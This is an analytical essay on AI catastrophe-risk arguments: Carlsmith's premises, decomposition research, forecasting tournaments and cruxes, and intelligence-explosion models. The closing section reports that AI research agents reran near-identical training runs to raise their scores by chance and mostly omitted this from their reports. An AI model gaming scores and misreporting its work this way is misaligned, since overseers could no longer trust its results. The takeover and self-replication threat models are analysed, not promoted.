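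Suppose each of six premises has a probability of either 90% or 30%, and a separate coin toss decides which. Each premise averages 60%, so the product averages 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the most common result, with three high values and three low ones, is only 2.0%. About two-thirds of the possible combinations give 2.0% or less, while six high values give 53%.

Someone who has to decide today, without knowing which combination is correct, should use the average rather than 2.0%, just as an insurer has to include rare large claims when setting prices. The spread matters if research could show whether the risk is high or low, because society could then take costly precautions only if it is high.

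The example assumes six separate coin tosses. If one toss decided all six premises, the average total would be 27% instead of 4.7%, although every premise would still average 60%. Carlsmith tried a rough version of this exercise and found that sampling from distributions narrowed the range of totals somewhat, but warned that the method missed some of the correlations. The choice between one toss and six is an implicit premise of any such simulation, and a reader who sees only the curve can't tell which the modeller chose.

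### Experiments on decomposition

Since 1978, psychologists have studied how breaking a question into parts changes people's answers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein began with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six main branches, including battery, fuel and ignition problems, and a seventh called "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

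Some people saw a fault tree for a car that won't start, with three of the main branches missing. They should have moved those failures to "all other problems". In one version, that category should have grown from 7.8% of failures to 46.8%, but Slovic and colleagues report that it only doubled. Participants made about a fifth of the necessary adjustment and attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else.

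A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject also failed to adjust fully for missing branches, but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

These results give a reason to suspect that Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the six premises is too small. Like "all other problems", it is a catch-all category, and people tend to underestimate those. But the reviewer who listed five ways to avoid catastrophe may also have underestimated the chance of avoiding it, by leaving out a sixth. The experiments also compared people's answers with each other, not with repair records, so they don't show that the fuller tree produced accurate estimates.

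Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the second brings more possibilities to mind and usually gets a higher probability. Unpacking a hypothesis in this way raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

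A writer could therefore make AI catastrophe seem more likely by replacing "AI causes a catastrophe" with "AI causes a catastrophe through a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a gradual loss of control or something else". Describing safety as "regulation, better training, a timely warning or some other development prevents a catastrophe" could make it seem less likely. Neither change adds evidence. A person can guard against this by unpacking both outcomes in equal detail, although nobody has a good way to measure whether two descriptions of AI's future are equally detailed.

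Breaking a question down tends to raise its estimated probability when it is unpacked into alternatives, but to lower it when it is divided into required steps. Support theory implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

The best-known evidence that decomposition can improve accuracy concerns quantities rather than probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong had people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating simpler quantities and multiplying them. A person might estimate how many nappies a country uses in a year by multiplying the number of babies by the number of nappies each one needs. Decomposition helped when the answer was an extreme number and people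 were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates of other quantities less accurate.

Decomposition improves an estimate when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and this has not yet been shown for several of Carlsmith's premises. A country's nappy use and the chance of AI catastrophe are both very uncertain, but people who have never thought about nappy use still know something about babies, which helps them estimate it in parts. It isn't clear that anyone knows more about the chance that a trillion-dollar AI failure would grow into the defeat of humanity than about the chance of catastrophe as a whole.

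### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened by breaking them into parts, a practice called probabilistic risk assessment. Besides fault trees, they use event trees, which start with an initial problem, such as a broken pipe, and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Each branch has a conditional probability. Carlsmith's argument is like a single path through an event tree, the one where every safeguard fails.

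According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the American nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA had preferred qualitative methods but began to use probabilistic assessment more after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

An early use of the method was the Reactor Safety Study, a multimillion-dollar estimate of the chance of a core melting, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A review committee praised the study's advances but was certain that it had understated its uncertainty, though the committee could not say by how much. The reasons included too little data and inconsistent treatment of how uncertainty in one part of the calculation affected the rest. Slovic and colleagues describe similar overconfidence among seven internationally known engineers who predicted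 how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) sets out a framework in which assessors trace pathways from an AI system's capabilities and other features to harm in society, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and record their evidence and assumptions. This makes it harder to overlook an entire route to harm than it is with a single chain of six premises. Reactor engineers can look up how often a certain kind of valve sticks, but nobody has comparable records of advanced AI systems seeking power. The written assumptions may therefore be more useful than the numbers, at least until more data is available.

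### What decomposition is good for

The evidence gives the most support to using decomposition to find out where people disagree. Carlsmith and Soares gave numbers for the same three premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 35% | 95% |
| The misaligned ones will disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
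| Total | 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's in unrounded figures, but very little of that gap comes from the first premise, which concerns when advanced AI will arrive. The last premise contributes most because, as their discussion shows, Soares expects a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage to be nearly able to kill everyone, and therefore expects society to get no useful warning. Comparing only the totals, 5% and 77%, would not have revealed this. Carlsmith's other reviewers also gave very different numbers for the premises.

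Decomposition can also show which future events are worth watching. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis on AMTAIR, describes research by McCaslin and colleagues (2024) on conditional trees, in which experts say how their estimate of a distant outcome would change if some earlier event happened. The experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 31.6% if an AI system caused a serious loss of administrative control by 2030, and at 14.3% if that did not happen. The questions this method produced had nine times the information value of standard questions on forecasting platforms. This is good evidence that decomposition helps people choose questions, but not that it makes their extinction estimates more accurate.

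Giving each step a probability also makes mistakes visible. The experts in that study gave the 2030 event a 37% chance. Weighting the two conditional estimates by 37% and 63% gives an overall risk of about 21%, but their direct estimate was 17%. The difference might come from combining different people's answers, or the experts might not have thought the conditions through. The same chapter attributes six premises to Carlsmith, with wording and probabilities that differ from those in the report. It gives the total as 5%, but the six probabilities multiply to 6.4%. Readers couldn't have found this discrepancy if the chapter had given only the total.

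There is much less support for treating the product as a measurement of the risk, or for ranking two risks by estimates with different numbers of steps. Someone who needs a number could estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, then in three steps and in six, and do the same for survival. The estimates for each outcome should agree, and the probabilities of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%. If one method gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and another gives a 22.5% chance of survival, averaging them would hide the fact that at least one calculation contains a premise the person doesn't believe, such as the claim that humanity needs all three things on Soares's list. They can look for that premise instead.

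## Whether explicit premises reduce disagreement about AI risk

Stating the premises of an argument about AI catastrophe could lead people who disagree about it to agree, show them where their disagreement lies, or make their estimates more accurate. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two people might discover that they differ only about how soon advanced AI will arrive and still be as far apart as before, or they might settle on the same estimate and both be wrong.

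### Where Carlsmith's reviewers parted

Carlsmith's six premises gave critics a common set of questions. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the draft and give their own probabilities. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives their conditional probabilities for each premise.

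| Reviewer | 1. Can build | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
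| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (group) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

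The table omits Soares, whose numbers the previous section compared with Carlsmith's, and an anonymous computer scientist who gave no number for premise 3. The overall figure is not always the product of the six premise probabilities; Kokotajlo's, for example, multiply to 44%.

Thorstad's total is far below everyone else's, almost entirely because of premises 3 and 5. For the eight other individual reviewers who answered all six questions, taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so the spread in their totals can be divided between the premises. Premises 3 and 5 each account for about 25% of that spread, premise 1 for 20%, premise 4 for 17%, premise 6 for 11% and premise 2 for only 2%. These reviewers therefore differ most over how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether a large failure would become total, and hardly at all over whether people will want to build them.

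Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that people will build the systems by 2070, but thinks a trillion-dollar failure is almost certain if they build misaligned ones. The engineer expects people to build the systems, but thinks they will probably prevent such a failure.

Surprisingly, the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build systems that are hard to align. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their doubts are about what would happen afterwards, so more evidence that alignment is difficult would do little to bring them closer to Carlsmith.

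Some of the disagreement is still about assumptions that the six premises don't state. Thorstad and Garfinkel gave the two lowest figures for premise 3, and both questioned instrumental convergence, which is not among the six. Several reviewers also brought up "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people in time. Kokotajlo attributed much of other people's optimism to these, and Nanda wanted them as a separate variable.

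The exercise located disagreements well but produced little agreement. Carlsmith wrote that he had not found the superforecasters' arguments very persuasive and had changed his view only slightly in response to their numbers. The reviewers mostly worked separately, though, so their answers don't show what a long discussion would have done.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, organised a four-month discussion among 169 experts and superforecasters, which it describes in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

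Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the estimates were 12% and 2.13%.

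Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores 38 of the 172 questions. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

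Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The results therefore give little reason to think the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

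The scores therefore give little help in choosing between the groups' estimates of extinction risk. They are also little help in judging whether explicit premises improve accuracy, because they compare kinds of forecaster rather than forecasts made with and without stated reasons. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this method works even when forecasters give no reasons.

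### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Critics of the tournament suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough, or had not understood them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

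The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. The participants were defending views they held, rather than playing devil's advocate.

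The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, and everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which here were usually questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate.

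The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the discussions may not have caused the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. That response was growing at the time because OpenAI had just released GPT-4.

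In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. Both groups mentioned, for example, the difficulty of killing everyone and developers' incentives to be careless. Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain their disagreement, although people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

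The study is good evidence that two months of careful discussion can leave people who disagree strongly still far apart. It had no comparison group that talked without looking for cruxes, so it can't show whether the search for cruxes helped. Its participants were selected because they disagreed strongly, so it also can't show how much a typical pair would have changed their views.

### What the best cruxes were worth

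Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. For each chosen crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely AI catastrophe would be if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues used these answers to calculate each crux's value of information, which measures how much a person should expect their estimate to change once the crux is resolved. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. This crux is fairly valuable for Alice because her estimate would change noticeably either way. An event that would raise her estimate sharply but has a one-in-a-million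 chance of happening would have a much lower value of information.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a crux. The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar testing group would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The table shows the forecasts of the pair with the median result, under the aliases the study gave them.

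| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining Blake's and Yael's odds gives a 22% chance that testers find the abilities. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.48. By their figures, one of the best cruxes in the study would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

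Even this small gain comes from how the outcomes are weighted, not from Blake and Yael moving toward each other. If testers find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake hardly changes, and the gap grows. It shrinks only if they find nothing. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, since a person who expected that should lower their estimate now. But the combined 22% is lower than Yael's own 31.5%, so it gives more weight to the reassuring outcome than Yael does.

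The sceptics face a similar limit. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that alone would make their current estimate higher than 0.1%. People with very low estimates will therefore have few cruxes that seem both likely and important. The participants also judged each crux separately, so several answers together might close more of the gap.

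Answers to other questions showed that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Many debates about AI concern whether such growth will happen, but even if that were settled, these participants would still disagree about what it meant.

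The crux values are rough. One question asked about two disasters by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often did not expect new policies to affect their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

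### Explaining how a policy works

Research on political disagreement once seemed to offer an easier method. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) asked people how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then asked them to explain step by step how the policies would work. Many people realized they understood less than they had thought and then took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for a position did not have this effect.

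If the result carried over to AI, a person who had to explain exactly how an AI system would defeat humanity, or how operators would stop it, might become less sure of their view. But Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications and found that participants' positions were no less extreme after they tried to explain the policies, although they rated their understanding lower.

The part that survived is still useful for finding implicit premises, because a person who notices a gap in their explanation knows where to look for one. But it doesn't seem to make people's views more moderate. Even if it did, those views wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since the truth about a policy, or about AI, may be extreme.

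### Double crux

Double crux is a method of discussion from the Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Two people state their disagreement as precisely as they can. Each then looks for a crux, a claim that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. They compare cruxes and look for one that they share but disagree about. That claim becomes the new topic, and they repeat the process until they reach something they can check.

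Suppose one person thinks that people will lose control of AI systems and another thinks they won't. They might discover that both views depend on whether operators will be able to switch off a system that thousands of businesses rely on, and that each of them would change their mind if they turned out to be wrong about this. They can then stop arguing about AI in general and study how companies have shut down other essential systems.

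Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of double crux. The adversarial collaboration is the closest thing to one, since its participants also met in pairs, restated each other's views and searched for shared cruxes. They mostly failed to find strong ones. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

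This is only weak evidence against double crux. The collaboration wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, whereas people using double crux can choose a theoretical claim, such as instrumental convergence. They also don't need to think the other answer is likely, only that it would change their minds. But the method assumes that people can tell which claims their conclusions depend on, and the three participants who changed their estimates because of politics are a reason to doubt that.

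### Rival explanations for the gap

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on a podcast, classifies the premises people disagree on as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The same categories help explain the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, whose participants seem to have differed on several kinds of premise.

The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed to a tiny population or economy for a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI would not qualify. When the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes before 2100, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were 7.6% for sceptics and 35% for the concerned. Whether the broader definition reduces the disagreement depends on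 the measure, because this gap is much smaller as a ratio than the one between 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe, but larger in percentage points.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance to at least one of these bad outcomes happening within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median sceptic expected that in 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Yet both groups thought there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagree less about when AI will become capable than about how long it would then take to become dominant. Sceptics mentioned, for example, the slow progress of robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people.

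A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering new evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. People with different priors can still disagree even if they interpret every new fact identically. Suppose a discovery multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by five. Someone at 0.1% moves to 0.5%, and someone at 25% moves to 62.5%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap has grown from about 25 to 62 percentage points.

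For each group, the most informative crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The alignment researchers' opinions would not affect the median sceptic. Participants probably planned to update because they thought people with good judgment would have a good reason for changing their minds, not simply to copy their peers, but the two groups disagreed about whose judgment to trust.

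**Worldview.** The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. Sceptics also thought extinction would require many steps, while the concerned group, like Soares, thought survival would. If people think this way, writing out every premise of an argument for catastrophe may make a sceptic less convinced, because each added premise looks like another way for the argument to fail.

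**Motivated reasoning.** Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the tournament may have searched for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, and made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after some years of ordinary progress would make similar forecasts.

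These explanations are compatible, and the data don't show how much each contributes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests running a similar project on another topic, which would help show whether the differences are about AI or about reasoning in general. The paper also raises the possibility that personality matters, since the sceptics seemed more conscientious about deadlines.

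Moral premises seem to have divided the groups less. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. People who will never agree on a probability may still agree on what to do, and they could miss this if they only try to bring their estimates closer together.

Newer surveys may show whether evidence can reduce disagreement that argument has not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that will give forecasts repeatedly over three years. In early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The institute also had to correct its presentation of one question, which it had treated as a forecast of AI progress when the question asked panellists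 to predict other panellists' judgments.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth round, in 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The ninth, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Repeating that question as AI advances would help show why the groups disagree. Their estimates should converge as the facts come in if they disagree mainly about facts and timing, but could stay apart for years if they disagree mainly about whom to trust or what counts as evidence.

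## Implicit premises in arguments about takeoff speed

Many people who expect a fast takeoff do so because they expect AI to take over AI research. A short version of their argument is:

> AI will soon do AI research. Therefore AI will quickly become superintelligent.

A superintelligent system would be far better than the best people at almost every mental task. "Quickly" and "superintelligent" appear only in the conclusion, so by the Rabbit Rule the argument needs at least one more premise. The premise usually suggested is that AI that does research produces better AI, which does better research. Hardly anyone denies that there would be some feedback of this kind, but people disagree about whether it would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating, and a little algebra shows what that depends on.

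### Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky

I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the "intelligence explosion" argument in a 1965 essay. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow. But improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little. If each new machine brought half as much improvement as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement.

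In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers added a premise that rules this out, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also limited the conclusion to a world without "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats takeoff speed as a question of returns on investment, namely how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, and otherwise dies out.

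### The argument in full

With its gaps filled, the short argument becomes:

1. AI will soon do AI research. (Stated.)
2. AI will do every research task that matters, so progress will never have to wait for people. (Implicit.)
3. As AI improves, the extra research it does will more than make up for further improvements being harder to find. (Implicit.)
4. Computing power and experiments will not hold the research back. (Implicit.)
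5. Nothing outside the laboratory, such as a law or an agreement to pause, will slow it. (Implicit.)
6. AI can improve far enough to become superintelligent before it reaches any limit. (Implicit.)
7. If lines 1 to 6 are true, AI will quickly become superintelligent. (Implicit.)
8. Therefore AI will quickly become superintelligent. (Stated.)

Line 3 plays the same role as Chalmers's thesis, and line 5 excludes the defeaters. The model below shows that line 7 can be false, even though it looks like a formality.

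### A model of the feedback

Economists often model research with an equation in which ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Applied to AI software, it says:

Growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, meaning how much a developer's AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Its growth rate is a proportion, like an interest rate. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, so a larger β means that each improvement slows the next one more.

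While people do the research, R grows only as fast as developers can hire them. If AI does it, R depends on S, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with S, and letting c absorb the difference in units, gives:

Growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is greater than 1. Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, the exponent is 0.1, and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If λ is 0.4, the exponent is −0.1, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%.

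The table shows what happens over ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, if the first doubling takes three months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling | up 7% | none | down 7% |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 3 months | 5.6 months |
| Time for all ten | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |

An explosion and a slowdown progress at similar speeds at first and diverge later. Ten doublings take less than twice as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.2. But when r is 1.2, each doubling takes 93% as long as the previous one, so the equation implies an infinite number of doublings in about 45 months. That can't happen, because software can't become infinitely efficient. Line 6 covers how far it gets before reaching a limit.

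The starting speed can matter more than r. If the first doubling took three years instead of three months, ten doublings would take 22 years even with r at 1.2. Lines 1 to 6 could then be true and the conclusion still false, so line 7 needs a further premise about how fast progress will be when AI takes over research. Conversely, a person can believe r is below 1 and still expect a fast takeoff. Suppose switching to AI researchers immediately multiplies research effort by eight. With λ at 0.4, the growth rate jumps by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3, and the ten doublings take 18 months, which is faster than the r = 1.2 case without the jump.

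### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past growth in software and research effort. If both have grown at steady rates, the growing effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty, and r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. If software doubled six times while research effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson conclude from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They call the result a software intelligence explosion because it would need no additional chips. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden modelled how large and fast the explosion might be, using the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, the diminishing returns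 to adding researchers, and r. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If r is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. Their model gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, made in 2024 from several kinds of software. Those estimates were below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Applying them to today's AI requires the implicit premise that language model research resembles one of these fields more than the other. Research effort is also hard to measure, since the number of researchers or code changes is a poor measure of how much good thinking went into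 the work.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the growth its supporters expect is implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find. For example, Bloom and colleagues found that continuing to double the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This example shows that β is above zero, but the short argument doesn't require β to be zero. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. That gives an r of about 5, so chip research still had high returns even as it became much harder. The true returns were probably lower, because the comparison leaves out the growing cost of chip factories and equipment. Even so, "ideas are getting harder to find" is a weak objection to line 3 without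 evidence about how *fast* this is happening.

Thorstad's point about measurement is harder to answer. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but some measures of performance, such as chess ratings, have risen only in fairly constant steps. If that is typical, ten doublings of S might bring ten similar steps in ability rather than a thousandfold increase in intelligence. The model leaves open how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so two people who think it takes five and fifty can agree about r and everything else in the equation.

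### What a shortage of computing power does

In the calculation so far, research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally, so research effort is the square root of the product of the two. If AI doubles the thinking but the experiments stay the same, research effort rises by only 41%.

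In the model, this halves the effect of λ, so growth accelerates only if r is above 2. With the earlier figures of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent changes from 0.1 to −0.2, and each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by 13% instead of raising it by 7%. The model then predicts a slowdown rather than an explosion, even though the estimate of r is unchanged.

But better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a more efficient method let a developer run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs would double and the condition would again be r above 1. Eth and Davidson consider two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch and the compute needed for experiments, and find possible workarounds for both.

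The workaround for experiments relies on the premise that small experiments show what will work in the largest systems. If researchers can only learn this by testing at full scale, efficient software helps less, because developers use the savings to build even larger systems and a full-scale test stays expensive. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI developers to estimate how well researchers' labour can substitute for computing power. They found that it substitutes well under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all if research needs experiments close to the largest scale. Their data can't settle line 4, because the answer depends on the assumption in dispute.

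### Can AI do all the research?

AI already does a good deal of AI research, so line 1 is close to true. Line 2 is more demanding because it covers every task that progress depends on. To track this, Epoch AI has divided an AI company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Such a list makes it easier to notice when a task has become a bottleneck, provided the list includes that task.

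Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the agents' work with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the agents to know about it. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

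Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol invented anything comparable. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Owen and Bye lowered this to 15% after accounting for the method's slowness and excluding gains from outside the task's rules, and the remaining improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. A company using such agents would have to check their work closely, which takes up the human time that automation is supposed to save.

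Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper scored higher, but still below the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in carrying out ideas, not just in finding them.

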